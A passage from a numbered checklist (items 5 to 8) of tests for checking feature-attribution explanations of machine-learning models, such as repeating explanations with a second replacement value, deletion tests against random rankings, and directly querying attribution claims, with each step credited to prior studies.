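5. **Explain a wrapped model that can't use one of the top-ranked features.** The wrapper is a proposal without a published trial behind it here. Its aim is close to that of the injected feature in the test by Tan and colleagues.
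6. **Repeat the explanation with a second replacement.** Jain and colleagues did this with eight fill colours. If the ranking changes, the attributions should only appear together with the replacement that produced them.
7. **Run a deletion test with a replacement that the explainer didn't use, against random rankings of the same units.** The random control comes from Hooker and colleagues. The separate replacement and the matched units are inferences from the results of Ademi and colleagues and of Song and colleagues.
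8. **Query the claim directly.** Change the top-ranked unit alone, then one with an attribution near zero, over the range that the question concerns. This is the remedy of Bilodeau and colleagues, and when its result contradicts the explanation on that question, the direct result should prevail.
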